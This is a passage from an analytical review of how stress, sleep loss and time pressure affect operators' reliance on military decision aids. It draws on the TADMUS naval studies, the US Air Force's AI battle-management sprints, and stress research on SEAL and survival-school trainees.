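Stress can also make people worse at the task, which gives them more reason to accept help. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested 42 students with and without acute stress on decisions that had objectively right answers, and found that stress impaired their decisions. The students had no decision aid. If stress lowers both an operator's own accuracy and their trust in the aid, the two effects push reliance in opposite directions, and no experiment yet shows which is stronger.

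Drilled routines may hold up better than judgement under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. A frightened crew might therefore keep hailing every unidentified aircraft, as it has practised, but miss the oddities that would normally prompt it to check a label.

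### Separating motivation from arousal

An experimenter can vary physical stress and the desire to be right independently to find out whether their effects differ. McGuire and Bernkopf did this in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*. They randomly assigned people to a stress condition, which used the Trier test, and to a motivation condition, which used money. Participants then learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other, that alternated every ten rounds.

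Money had a stronger effect than stress on whether people relied on the more reliable partner, and neither had much effect on their use of the less reliable one. People took longest to decide when they were both stressed and motivated. They generally took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially advice from the more reliable partner. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that rejecting good advice involved more deliberate thought. More thought does not necessarily lead to better decisions, though. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* also slowed down, but they accepted more errors.

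The same separation is possible with shocks. Random shocks add arousal but give the operator no reason to try harder. A shock for each wrong decision is both a threat and an incentive, so a change in reliance could come from either. A trial also needs separate manipulation checks, such as a question about how much the result matters to check the incentive and a recording of heart rate or skin conductance to check arousal. Johnson asked about importance but did not report a bodily measure, so readers can't tell whether the diagnosis meant to frighten participants did so.

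Higher stakes can also make people especially cautious about one kind of error. Suppose one air-defence crew has just seen photographs of an airliner that a missile battery shot down by mistake, and another has seen a ship burning after its crew failed to fire. Both crews care a great deal about being right, but the first will probably question more "foe" labels and the second will probably accept more of them, without either getting better at telling wrong labels from right ones. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar tendency even after telling participants that both errors would kill civilians. When the robot disagreed with them, participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than "ally" to "enemy".

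## How have military trials of decision aids put operators under pressure?

Military trials have mostly put crews under pressure by giving them too much to do and too little time, and by making it unclear what was on the screen. The best documented of these trials followed the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and destroyed it just seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board.

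The year before, the commander of another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, had made the opposite mistake. He judged that an approaching Iraqi jet was not a threat, and its missiles killed dozens of his sailors. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, say the two cases prompted a Navy research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). An aid that simply made crews readier to fire might have protected the Stark, but it would have made another mistaken attack like the Vincennes's more likely.

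### Crowded and ambiguous screens

The TADMUS researchers used a simulated combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby aircraft and ships and decides how to respond. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes a laboratory with six networked computer stations that imitated those on a cruiser like the Vincennes. The researchers focused mainly on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who make the main decisions together.

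The researchers varied workload and ambiguity. They set workload by the number of contacts (aircraft and vessels) on the display. In the Persian Gulf, 120 to 180 contacts can be ordinary traffic at any one time, and the crew has to find the few that matter. To create ambiguity, the researchers wrote scenarios in which friendly countries had reasons to change sides and several countries flew the same Western equipment. An aircraft of uncertain origin would then approach the ship and ignore its warnings.

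The flight data did not make clear whether an aircraft was a threat. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft that slows down may be taking aim or may have an innocent reason. A crew with full information would weigh about twelve such clues, and two or three are rarely enough to judge an aircraft's intent.

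The same scenarios created time pressure without a countdown. In one example from *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith's 1999 plan for the programme's last experiment, the rules of engagement required crews to confirm that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In narrow waters, a hostile aircraft could be close enough to launch a weapon before it had left that airspace. This is closer to how deadlines arise at sea than a fixed number of seconds, but it is harder to compare between crews, because a crew that notices the aircraft late has less time to act.

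The pilot trials involved no physical hardship. Each session lasted about four hours, and the first hour and a half was orientation and training. Afterwards the two senior officers completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. High scores can confirm that the work was heavy but not that it was stressful, because an officer may find a scenario very demanding and still be calm.

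In ten such sessions of three scenarios each, observers recorded 148 errors, about five per scenario. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. On 21 occasions, nobody acted on information that a team member had passed on. Crews issued ten warnings too late and only two too early. Under pressure in this simulator, then, crews erred mostly by acting late or not at all, rather than through the hasty action people associate with the Vincennes.

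It is hard to say how many of these errors the pressure caused. Eighteen of the 33 lost pictures came from one scenario. Crews were still learning to use the simulator and got better from one scenario to the next. Some officers also did badly because the people at the other four stations passed information late, so Hutchins and Kowalski planned to replace those people with trained confederates.

The scenarios had no clear ending, because in most real encounters of this kind the aircraft flies away. That made them realistic but left the researchers without a right answer to score against, so they scored the steps that crews took, such as whether they used all their sources of information. A trial of reliance also needs a right answer, because researchers cannot count how often a crew accepted wrong advice unless they know which advice was wrong. Scenario writers could specify the aircraft's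 identity and intention in the script and still have it fly away without revealing either to the crew.

### An aid that shows its evidence

The programme's prototype aid displayed information so that officers could take it in quickly, and left most decisions to them. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows what is known about the situation. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the researchers built mainly status displays.

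The top half of the screen was for quick decisions about a single aircraft. It showed the aircraft's speed, height and course, and the aid's label of "threat" or "non-threat". A graph showed the aircraft's path and the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Below the graph, a row of bars showed the earliest and latest times at which each planned response, such as a warning or a decoy, would work.

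The path graph addressed a mistake that crews had sometimes made in earlier simulator trials, which was to misremember whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Members of the Vincennes crew had made the same mistake. Crews in the simulator trials also kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later.

The lower half of the screen was for harder cases. One panel listed the evidence for and against the aid's assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For instance, the officer might have to assume that an aircraft was armed to treat it as a threat, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. Other panels compared the contact with typical threats and ranked all the contacts by priority.

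An evidence panel lets a crew check the aid's verdict with little effort, which should matter most when they are hurried. However, the panel drew on the same sensor data as the verdict, so the crew could use it to spot a verdict that fitted the data badly, but not an error in the data. To find such an error, they still needed a radio call or a second aircraft.

### What the 1996 evaluation found

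Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the aid with eight teams of expert naval officers. Each team did two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added, making 32 runs in all. The researchers rotated the order so practice would not favour either condition. Every scenario presented a very high number of contacts in a short time, and many were ambiguous.

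| Measure | Effect of adding the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | Similar |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and aiming of radar at contacts | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |

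Finding the dangerous aircraft sooner gives the crew more time to decide. The officers also liked the aid, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the aid 66% of the time.

The statistical evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The test on sensor-data messages has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of observations from only eight teams. Observations from the same team tend to resemble each other, and the p-value was already close to 0.05. The lack of any difference in warnings is also hard to interpret. The researchers had predicted that officers with a better picture of the situation would delay provocative actions. After the number of warnings did not change, several experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a confident commander might reasonably hold off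 on issuing them.

The evaluation supports the claim that the aid helped experienced crews in demanding scenarios. It provides little evidence on whether pressure changed their reliance on the aid, because Morrison and colleagues did not include easy scenarios for comparison. They also did not report how often officers accepted or rejected the aid's correct and incorrect verdicts. Viewing time does not measure reliance, because an officer who looks at a display two thirds of the time may be following its verdict or checking it.

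Officers mostly used the quick-look panels in the top half of the screen, and they valued the evidence panel for ambiguous contacts when they had time to read it. Similarly, giving Tatasciore and Loft's participants more information about an aid's reasoning did not undo the harm of a short deadline.

The last TADMUS experiment was to compare eight six-person teams that had the aid and special training with eight that had neither. Five other teams had already used the aid without the training while the researchers refined the procedure. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare the teamwork of these five teams with that of the other two groups, which could help separate the effect of the aid from that of the training. They did not plan to vary fatigue. They planned to measure "workload and fatigue" with the Task Load Index, but none of its six scales covers tiredness.

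Their most useful addition was an eye tracker that recorded, 250 times a second, where the tactical action officer was looking. With an aid designed to be wrong sometimes, such a recording could show whether an officer who accepted a wrong verdict had looked at the contrary evidence first.

### Software built in two weeks

In 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials with more emphasis on speed. The operators are mainly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a mission. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build tools for one step of the battle managers' work. The Air Force compares the operators' performance with and without the tools.

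The first sprint, in April 2025, tested decisions about what could be done with an object on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), average decision time fell sevenfold when operators had the tools. The software handled more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error".

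All the battle managers worked unaided first, then faced similar scenarios with the tools. Unlike Morrison and colleagues, the Air Force did not rotate the order, so practice could have contributed to the improvement, as it had in the first TADMUS sessions. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could more easily have hidden a small rise in errors caused by the tools, if operators would have made fewer mistakes the second time without them.

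### Fast plans and subtle mistakes

The second sprint, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, also known as the Department of Defense, 2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

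Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the sprints, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The software left out a relevant fact, though the rest of the plan could have been correct. Because it didn't invent anything, the error isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, despite the headline.

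Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. His remarks don't contradict the official claim about accuracy, because people's plans may have failed just as often, though perhaps for different reasons. A battle manager who forgets a tanker aircraft will probably forget it in one plan, whereas software with no weather data could propose unsuitable weapons in all ten. An operator who compared those ten plans with each other would not notice the error.

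Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from Claude's figures that the software was about 400 times as fast as people, counting only the time to write the plans. If an officer needed one minute to check each of the software's ten plans, writing and checking them would take about 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or 61 seconds per plan. People took 320 seconds to write each plan, so the software would be about five times as fast, even if the people's plans needed no checking.

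An officer given 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds to check each one, which is too short. A person or a system therefore has to choose a few to show, and the officer relies on that choice as well as on the plans.

### Nineteen minutes against one

Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part in the third sprint, in September 2025, which required complete plans combining air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare. Its results, as Henley reports them in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, are the most striking of the series.

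| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The organisers observed no hallucinations. The simulation could not fully represent the weather, which had caused trouble in the previous sprint, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

The 97% figure is for the best tool from seven development teams, while the 48% is for people in general. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with people in general, or the best tool with the best crew. Henley doesn't give figures for the average tool or the best crew, or report how many plans the judges assessed and whether they knew which ones came from software.

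Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds details from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The developers of the best tool had reorganised all the data and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The operators had to remember the briefing, and often forgot or confused parts of it. Most knew air operations rather than the other fields, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified substitutes for their normal data.

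The pressure on operators was deliberate. Ohlund said, "They have to be stressed", and described people demanding their plans immediately. The operators had one hour for the problems. It isn't clear how tight that limit was, because it depends on the number of problems. A crew that needs 19 minutes per problem could easily finish two in an hour, but not ten.

The 48% reflects the combined effect of a deadline, unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar data. The Air Force has published no result for the same people with plenty of time, or for hurried people with familiar problems, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to stress. The quality of the plans might have depended more on the crew's expertise than on whether they had an hour or a whole day.

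Unfamiliar problems also make a machine's plans harder to check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of the service's command-and-control programmes, argues for limiting AI at first to narrow uses. In these, operators have a good sense of what the results should look like. An officer who has never planned electronic warfare lacks that sense, and may have to accept or reject the plan without being able to judge it.

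Even the best tool would leave operators some bad plans to catch. If 97% of plans are viable and the failures are independent, a menu of ten contains at least one bad plan about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If one missing fact spoils several plans, fewer menus will contain a bad plan, but those that do will tend to contain more of them. An operator who has seen dozens of sound plans in a row has good reason to relax. The sprint's published results don't show how many of the remaining 3% anyone noticed.

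### Three tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in one event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third built the full plan. Members of the Space Force joined the crews. An Air Force captain says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now do five or six in the same time.

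That is one person's impression after a week of practice, during which the developers sat directly behind the operators and improved the tools to suit them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed significantly faster decisions. He gave no error rates.

Errors deserve more attention in a chain of tools than in a single tool, because each tool builds on the output of the one before. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, independently, and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, the final plan would be sound only 73% of the time. A mistake in the first step, such as choosing the wrong target, would also be harder for the operator to notice in a finished plan, with fuel, routes and timings all worked out around it.

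Another sprint in July 2026 again included unaided and aided runs. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during scenarios, but gives no performance figures. Changing the rules is a promising way to study reliance under pressure. Software that has not been updated with the new rule will keep recommending actions that are now illegal, and the experimenter knows exactly when its advice became wrong. The Washington State University experiment on sleep loss used the same kind of reversal, and tired people did worst at that point.

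### Speed without a measure of judgement

The Air Force has good evidence that these tools produce plans much faster than people do, and some evidence that the tools' best plans are better than people's. Neither finding shows how well people judge a machine's plans under pressure. The public accounts of the sprints don't include how often operators approved a bad plan or rejected a good one. They also include no comparison of rested and tired crews, or of short and long deadlines with the same tool.

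Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' workload and teamwork in the second sprint. According to the official summary, AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process", but the summary includes no workload scores. The Air Force may have more detailed unpublished results.

In published remarks, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", although she had begun as a sceptic and came to trust it more. Her growing trust could be a sensible adjustment to a useful tool or the start of overreliance. Distinguishing the two would require a record of which plans she accepted and which she corrected.

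Such a record should take little extra work to make. The sprints already have people who judge whether each plan is valid, and in July 2026 software tracked the operators' work in real time. If the Air Force also logged which plans the operators approved, it could calculate overreliance and underreliance directly. Experimenters might have to plant some bad plans to get enough of them, because a tool with 97% valid plans produces only about three bad ones in a hundred.

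The operators' role in the sprints could also distort the result. At MASH they were expert evaluators, told to probe the software's logic and report its limits to its developers. People looking for faults will find more of them than people trying to get through a night's targets, so acceptance rates from these events would probably understate overreliance in service.

### Real vehicles and real danger

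In the US Army's 2020 live-fire trial of robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers riding in modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled uncrewed vehicles based on the M113 personnel carrier. This exposed them to stressors that trials in an office lack, including noise, dust and the motion of a tracked vehicle. Handling live weapons also gave them a real reason to be careful.

Live ammunition also rules out the most informative test, in which the aid labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy and the experimenter sees whether the operator fires. This can be done in a simulator, but on a firing range nobody can take that risk with an occupied vehicle, and safety staff will stop a dangerous shot before it happens. A live-fire trial can therefore show whether soldiers can operate the equipment while being shaken about, but testing whether they accept a lethal mistake by the aid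 requires disabled weapons or a simulator.

Real danger may also make people trust a machine less. The War Zone describes tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. One anecdote can't establish a tendency, and the pilot may have been right, but operators at a desk in Las Vegas are in no physical danger, so they don't have his reason to switch an assistant off.

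### What Pentagon guidance asks for

Congress requires operational tests under realistic combat conditions. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets separate procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The DASH events are experiments for developing software rather than tests of finished equipment, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools in the third sprint was ready for operational use.

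The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which applies to the earlier, developmental stage of testing, covers human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Testers would need to record behaviour as well as stated trust, because the two did not match among the tired sonar operators Smith and colleagues studied.

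A 2021 framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, recommends that evaluators assess the operator's "mental workload or fatigue", along with training, attitudes and other traits, because any of these may explain why a human-machine team fails. The advice is sound, but measuring fatigue in a well-rested crew won't show how that crew would use the aid after two nights of broken sleep, so testers who want to learn this have to keep some of the crews awake.

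## How close can a trial come to the pressure of combat?

Researchers have come closest to the pressure of combat on the courses that armed forces run to select or harden their members. Trainees go for days with little sleep or food, and on some courses instructors threaten and hit them. Most studies find that people think much worse in these conditions. Researchers do not seem to have given trainees a decision aid in any of these studies, so they can only infer how people this exhausted or frightened would treat a machine's advice.

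### What harsh training does to thinking

The selection course for the SEALs, a US Navy special operations force, includes Hell Week, which *Stress, Mindsets, and Success in Navy SEALs Special Warfare Training* describes as five and a half days of nearly non-stop work with about 45 minutes of sleep a night. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance*, tested 68 trainees before the week and twice during it. After about 73 hours, the share of targets they spotted while watching a screen had fallen from 90% to 53%, and their false alarms had almost tripled. They took 50% longer to aim a rifle, and their shots spread more than twice as widely. In a test of short-term memory, correct answers fell by 16%.

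These averages probably understate the damage. Tharion and colleagues were testing caffeine, and about three quarters of the trainees had taken 100 to 300 milligrams of it an hour or so before the first test in Hell Week. The larger doses improved vigilance, so the group would probably have missed more targets without caffeine.

*The fog of war* compares SEAL trainees with officers of the Rangers, an elite US Army unit, on the same computer tests. The officers had served nine years on average, and the trainees three. In a 53-hour exercise in the heat, the officers slept about three hours and lost 4.1 kilograms, mostly water. Both groups got much worse at everything tested, from simple reactions to logical reasoning, and the declines were greater than those typical of drunkenness or sedating drugs.

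The engineering students in Berlin checked an aid's diagnoses more carefully after a night without sleep. The extra checking took some spare mental capacity, which people who miss nearly half the targets in front of them may not have.

Some older trials of sustained operations, in which units work around the clock for days, used tasks closer to those that decision aids now support. Louis Banderet and colleagues (1981) put US artillery fire-direction teams, which turn requests for fire into instructions for the guns, through simulated combat. Teams that expected to continue for more than three days gave up after about two. In Britain in the 1970s, Diana Haslam kept infantry platoons on exercise for up to nine days, allowing each platoon either no sleep, an hour and a half a night or three hours a night. The platoon without sleep lasted four nights, while most of the men allowed three hours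 finished the exercise. Neither programme tested whether people would accept a computer's recommendations.

Survival schools, which teach people at risk of capture how to cope with captivity, add fear by having instructors play the captors. In *Cognitive function, stress hormones, heart rate and nutritional status during simulated captivity*, Lieberman, Farina and colleagues (2016) tested 60 men at the US Army's survival school and found losses in reasoning, attention and working memory. In *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers*, Morgan, Doran and colleagues (2006) found similar losses in memory among 184 special operations personnel.

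Most such studies compare trainees with their own earlier scores, but a Belgian experiment used a separate control group. In *High-intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases, and impairs working memory*, Taverniers, Van Ruysseveldt and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 13 special forces candidates to a harsh mock prisoner-of-war exercise and 14 to a control condition without stress. The exercise raised cortisol sharply and impaired memory. It was also extremely strenuous, so fear may not have caused all of the impairment.

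In a Swedish study, *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) followed 53 trainees through about 24 hours of mock captivity. Cortisol rose, but reaction-time tests showed no measurable decline, although several trainees "froze" during the exercise. They took the tests just after it ended, when the threat had gone, and a person who froze for half a minute in an interrogation may do well on a tablet afterwards. A trial that tests operators only after the stressful part is over could also miss lapses that happened during it.

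### Stress hormones in training and in war

Survival training seems to provoke a much stronger bodily response than laboratory methods such as a fake job interview or holding a hand in ice water. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) says that mock interrogation raises cortisol and noradrenaline more than a first night landing on an aircraft carrier or a first skydive. In *Hormone profiles in humans experiencing military survival training* (Morgan, 2000), a study of 109 people, cortisol was highest after interrogation and had not returned to normal when the researchers took their recovery samples. The size of the difference between survival training and laboratory methods is hard to estimate, because studies take samples at different hours and cortisol follows a daily cycle.

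Very few stress measurements have been taken in combat, and they aren't always higher than those from training. In Vietnam in the 1960s, the psychiatrist Peter Bourne and colleagues measured traces of stress hormones in the urine of seven helicopter ambulance medics. The levels were about the same on days when the medics flew as on days when they didn't. In a Special Forces team that expected an attack on its camp, the officers' levels rose but most of the enlisted men's fell. Both groups were very small and made up of experienced men, and urine collected over a day can hide a short peak. Even so, the results suggest that people who regularly face real danger can have a milder hormonal response than trainees in a mock prison camp.

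A strong stress response doesn't necessarily mean poor thinking. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study of 44 soldiers in which those whose cortisol rose more tended to perform better under interrogation, with a correlation of 0.45. Their instructors scored the performance, so the measure was partly subjective. A tester who raised operators' cortisol to a level recorded in combat therefore wouldn't know whether their judgement had changed as it would in combat.

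### What training leaves out

Trainees know that their instructors don't intend to kill them, and Wisén and colleagues point out that trainees can reduce the stress by reminding themselves that it is only an exercise. SEAL candidates, unlike an air-defence crew facing incoming missiles, can also quit at any time, and most who start the course don't finish it.

Trainees also don't kill anyone or lose a comrade. An operator whose comrade died yesterday because the aid labelled an attacking aircraft "friend" might reject every "friend" label today, or might fire on anything the aid labels "foe". There seems to be no experiment on how grief or having killed affects reliance on an aid, and a convincing one is difficult to imagine.

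Armed forces can reproduce weeks of strain more easily. Lieberman, Castellani and Young (2009), in *Cognitive function and mood during acute cold stress after extended military training*, tested 15 men immediately after the 61-day Ranger course and again after periods of recovery. The course had impaired their thinking and mood, and four hours in air at 10°C worsened their vigilance and mood further. But few trials of software could keep operators for two months, and even the Ranger course, unlike combat, ends on a set date.

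Not knowing when the strain will end could matter a good deal. People who know they can stop at six o'clock can use all their remaining effort by then, but people who don't know when they can stop have reason to save some. Checking an aid's advice takes effort, so operators might check less during an open-ended campaign than after the same time in a trial with a known end. Banderet's study of artillery teams suggests that expectations affect how long people keep going, but the teams had no advice to check.

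*War Psychiatry*, a US military textbook, describes psychiatric casualties of continuous, highly lethal fighting, as in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, who suffered from anxiety together with physical and emotional exhaustion. Trials that induce fear and fatigue separately would miss that combination.

### Getting used to the trial

Even very harsh treatment can lose some of its effect with repetition. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, a study at a US survival school, found raised cortisol after each of two interrogations. By the last session of captivity, cortisol no longer differed from normal for the time of day. The last sample didn't directly follow an interrogation, so the drop may reflect recovery rather than habituation. In the Swedish study, trainees who had started well rested were also back to normal levels in the later part of the exercise, while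 those who had started exhausted were not. A crew that goes through the same frightening scenario six times will probably be calmer in the sixth, so if it always gets the aid last, the aid will seem to have calmed it.

Operators in a trial also expect the aid to fail, since they know that somebody is testing it. If an aid in service mislabels one aircraft in a thousand and an operator sees 50 aircraft per watch, the operator will see a wrong label about once in 20 watches. To get enough data, an experimenter may plant five wrong labels among 50, and an alert operator will soon learn that the aid needs watching. The trial may then show operators checking the aid often, when they would check it much less after a quiet month at sea. Frightening the operators wouldn't correct this, because they are checking in response to what they have learned about the aid.

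### Why single stressors don't add up

Researchers often can't predict the combined effect of lost sleep, heat and hunger by measuring each one separately and adding up the results. *Understanding stressors in combination* (Hinde, Wright and Walker, 2026), a review from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, explains why. The joint effect of two stressors can equal the sum of their separate effects, exceed it or fall short of it. The effects often add up when the stressors act on the body in different ways, but often don't when they act in similar ways. A severe enough stressor may cause nearly all the harm, so that adding a second changes little.

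Hinde and colleagues describe a shooting experiment by Salmon and colleagues in which the effects of cold, thin air and exercise did not seem to simply add together. Before exercise, people shot a pistol about 14% less accurately in the cold than at a comfortable temperature. When the air was both cold and thin, as on a mountain, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that in comfortable conditions. After exercise, the cold alone no longer made a significant difference, but cold and thin air together reduced accuracy by 17%.

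The effects of hunger are similarly hard to isolate. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reports that soldiers on courses with too little food often think less well, but that in laboratory studies two days of underfeeding alone impaired thinking only during exercise. In a trial reviewed by Hinde and colleagues, Rognum and colleagues gave nine soldiers 8,000 kilocalories a day during a field exercise and the other 15 only 1,500. All of them slept less than two hours in total over 107 hours. Physical performance fell in both groups, and the extra food did not lessen the decline, probably because lack of sleep caused most of it.

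Reliance on an aid could behave in the same way. As an invented example, suppose rested operators with plenty of time accept 30% of an aid's wrong labels. A deadline alone raises this to 50%. A night without sleep alone lowers it to 20%, because the tired operators know they are impaired and spend a few more seconds checking, as the Berlin students did. Adding the two changes predicts 40% for tired operators with a deadline. But the deadline removes the extra time they would have spent checking, so the true figure could easily be 50% or more. No experiment seems to have measured how lost sleep and a deadline affect reliance on an aid both separately and together.

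Such an experiment quickly becomes large. To separate the effects of three stressors, a researcher needs eight conditions: no stressors, each one alone, each pair, and all three. Running every condition with and without the aid makes 16. Ten crews in each would mean 160 crews, whereas the naval evaluation of the TADMUS aid had eight. The same crews could return for several conditions, but they would need days to recover in between and would know the aid better each time. Hinde and colleagues suggest concentrating on stressors that commanders can do something about, such as sleep and food.

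### Measuring people in the mud

Researchers on a real course often have to accept incomplete data. The SEAL trainees carried monitors that sounded tones for them to answer. Twelve monitors recorded nothing, and after three and a half hours fewer than half still worked, most likely because they had gone underwater. Hinde and colleagues cite a Norwegian study whose researchers had no access to special forces candidates during the hardest week and could measure them only before and after it. They could tell that the candidates had got worse but not when. An earlier Norwegian team had built tests into each morning of a course, so it could follow the decline.

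Trainees' careers also depend on these courses, so instructors have good reason to keep scientists from interfering. A decision aid would be harder to fit into a course than saliva sampling, because trainees would need time to learn it and a dry place to use it.

Interviewing people afterwards is a poor substitute for recording what they do. At the Navy survival school, Morgan and colleagues questioned trainees about an interrogation they had undergone a day and a half earlier. When the researchers asked neutrally whether there had been a telephone in the room, 10% of trainees described one, and 98% did when the question implied that there had been. The researchers also showed some trainees a photograph of a stranger soon after the interrogation, while asking about the interrogator. Later, 76% of them picked the stranger out of a set of photographs as their interrogator, compared with 8%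 of those who hadn't seen the picture.

All these trainees had been under stress, so the study can't show that stress made them more suggestible. The finding still matters for debriefings, because an operator who is asked "What did you make of the warning on the left of the screen?" may come to remember a warning they never noticed.

### The dispute over fidelity

Researchers disagree about how much of combat a trial has to reproduce. Some think it only needs to reproduce the mental demands of the task, such as ambiguous data, competing jobs and too little time. In their view, adding danger and discomfort raises the cost of the trial without changing its results much.

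The naval simulators provide some of the best evidence for this view. Crews who were safe in a laboratory made one of the mistakes the Vincennes crew had made, about whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* adds that simulations with lost sleep, hard exercise and little food consistently impair physical and mental performance, as harsh field training does. It also notes that security rules and ethics boards limit research in live operations anyway.

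This evidence shows that a laboratory can produce the same kinds of error as combat, but not that they occur equally often. An error that one simulator crew in ten makes might affect half of crews under fire, or fewer than one in ten if fear makes people concentrate.

The opposing view is that results from people who aren't afraid don't carry over to people who are. Much of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. According to a Police1 report on one of Morgan's survival-school studies, some earlier experiments with films or re-enactments of crimes had supported the popular idea that stress improves memory. In the survival schools, however, many trainees failed to recognise a man who had interrogated them face to face. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) pooled many experiments and found that high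 stress reduced accuracy, with a modest average effect size of −0.31. In the eyewitness studies, the effect was notably larger when researchers staged a crime than when they created stress in other ways.

A staged crime may well be more frightening than a burst of noise, but the witness also has to remember the thief who caused the fear, whereas noise has nothing to do with the memory test. The finding could therefore mean that stress should come from the task itself, which a trial can arrange without making the stress more intense. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports that researchers in different fields generally agree that stress during recall impairs memory. They disagree about stress during the event, and those who find less harm tend to use simple materials such as word lists. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about the materials and have little to do with fear.

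Neither side has tested its view on decision aids. A test would give similar groups of operators the same aid, with the same planted errors, in a quiet room, a stressful simulator and a harsh field exercise. If operators accepted wrong labels about as often in all three settings, armies could save a lot of money by running trials in quiet rooms.

Until somebody does this, the first view seems reasonable for finding serious faults in an aid. If calm operators can't find the contrary evidence on a display in 30 seconds, frightened ones are unlikely to do better. Using a calm trial to choose between two displays is riskier, because narrowed attention may change which one works better. A calm trial can't support a claim such as "crews will accept 20% of wrong labels in battle". A harsh exercise can't fully support such a claim either, though it would probably give a better idea of how much the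 figure might change.

### What records from a war could add

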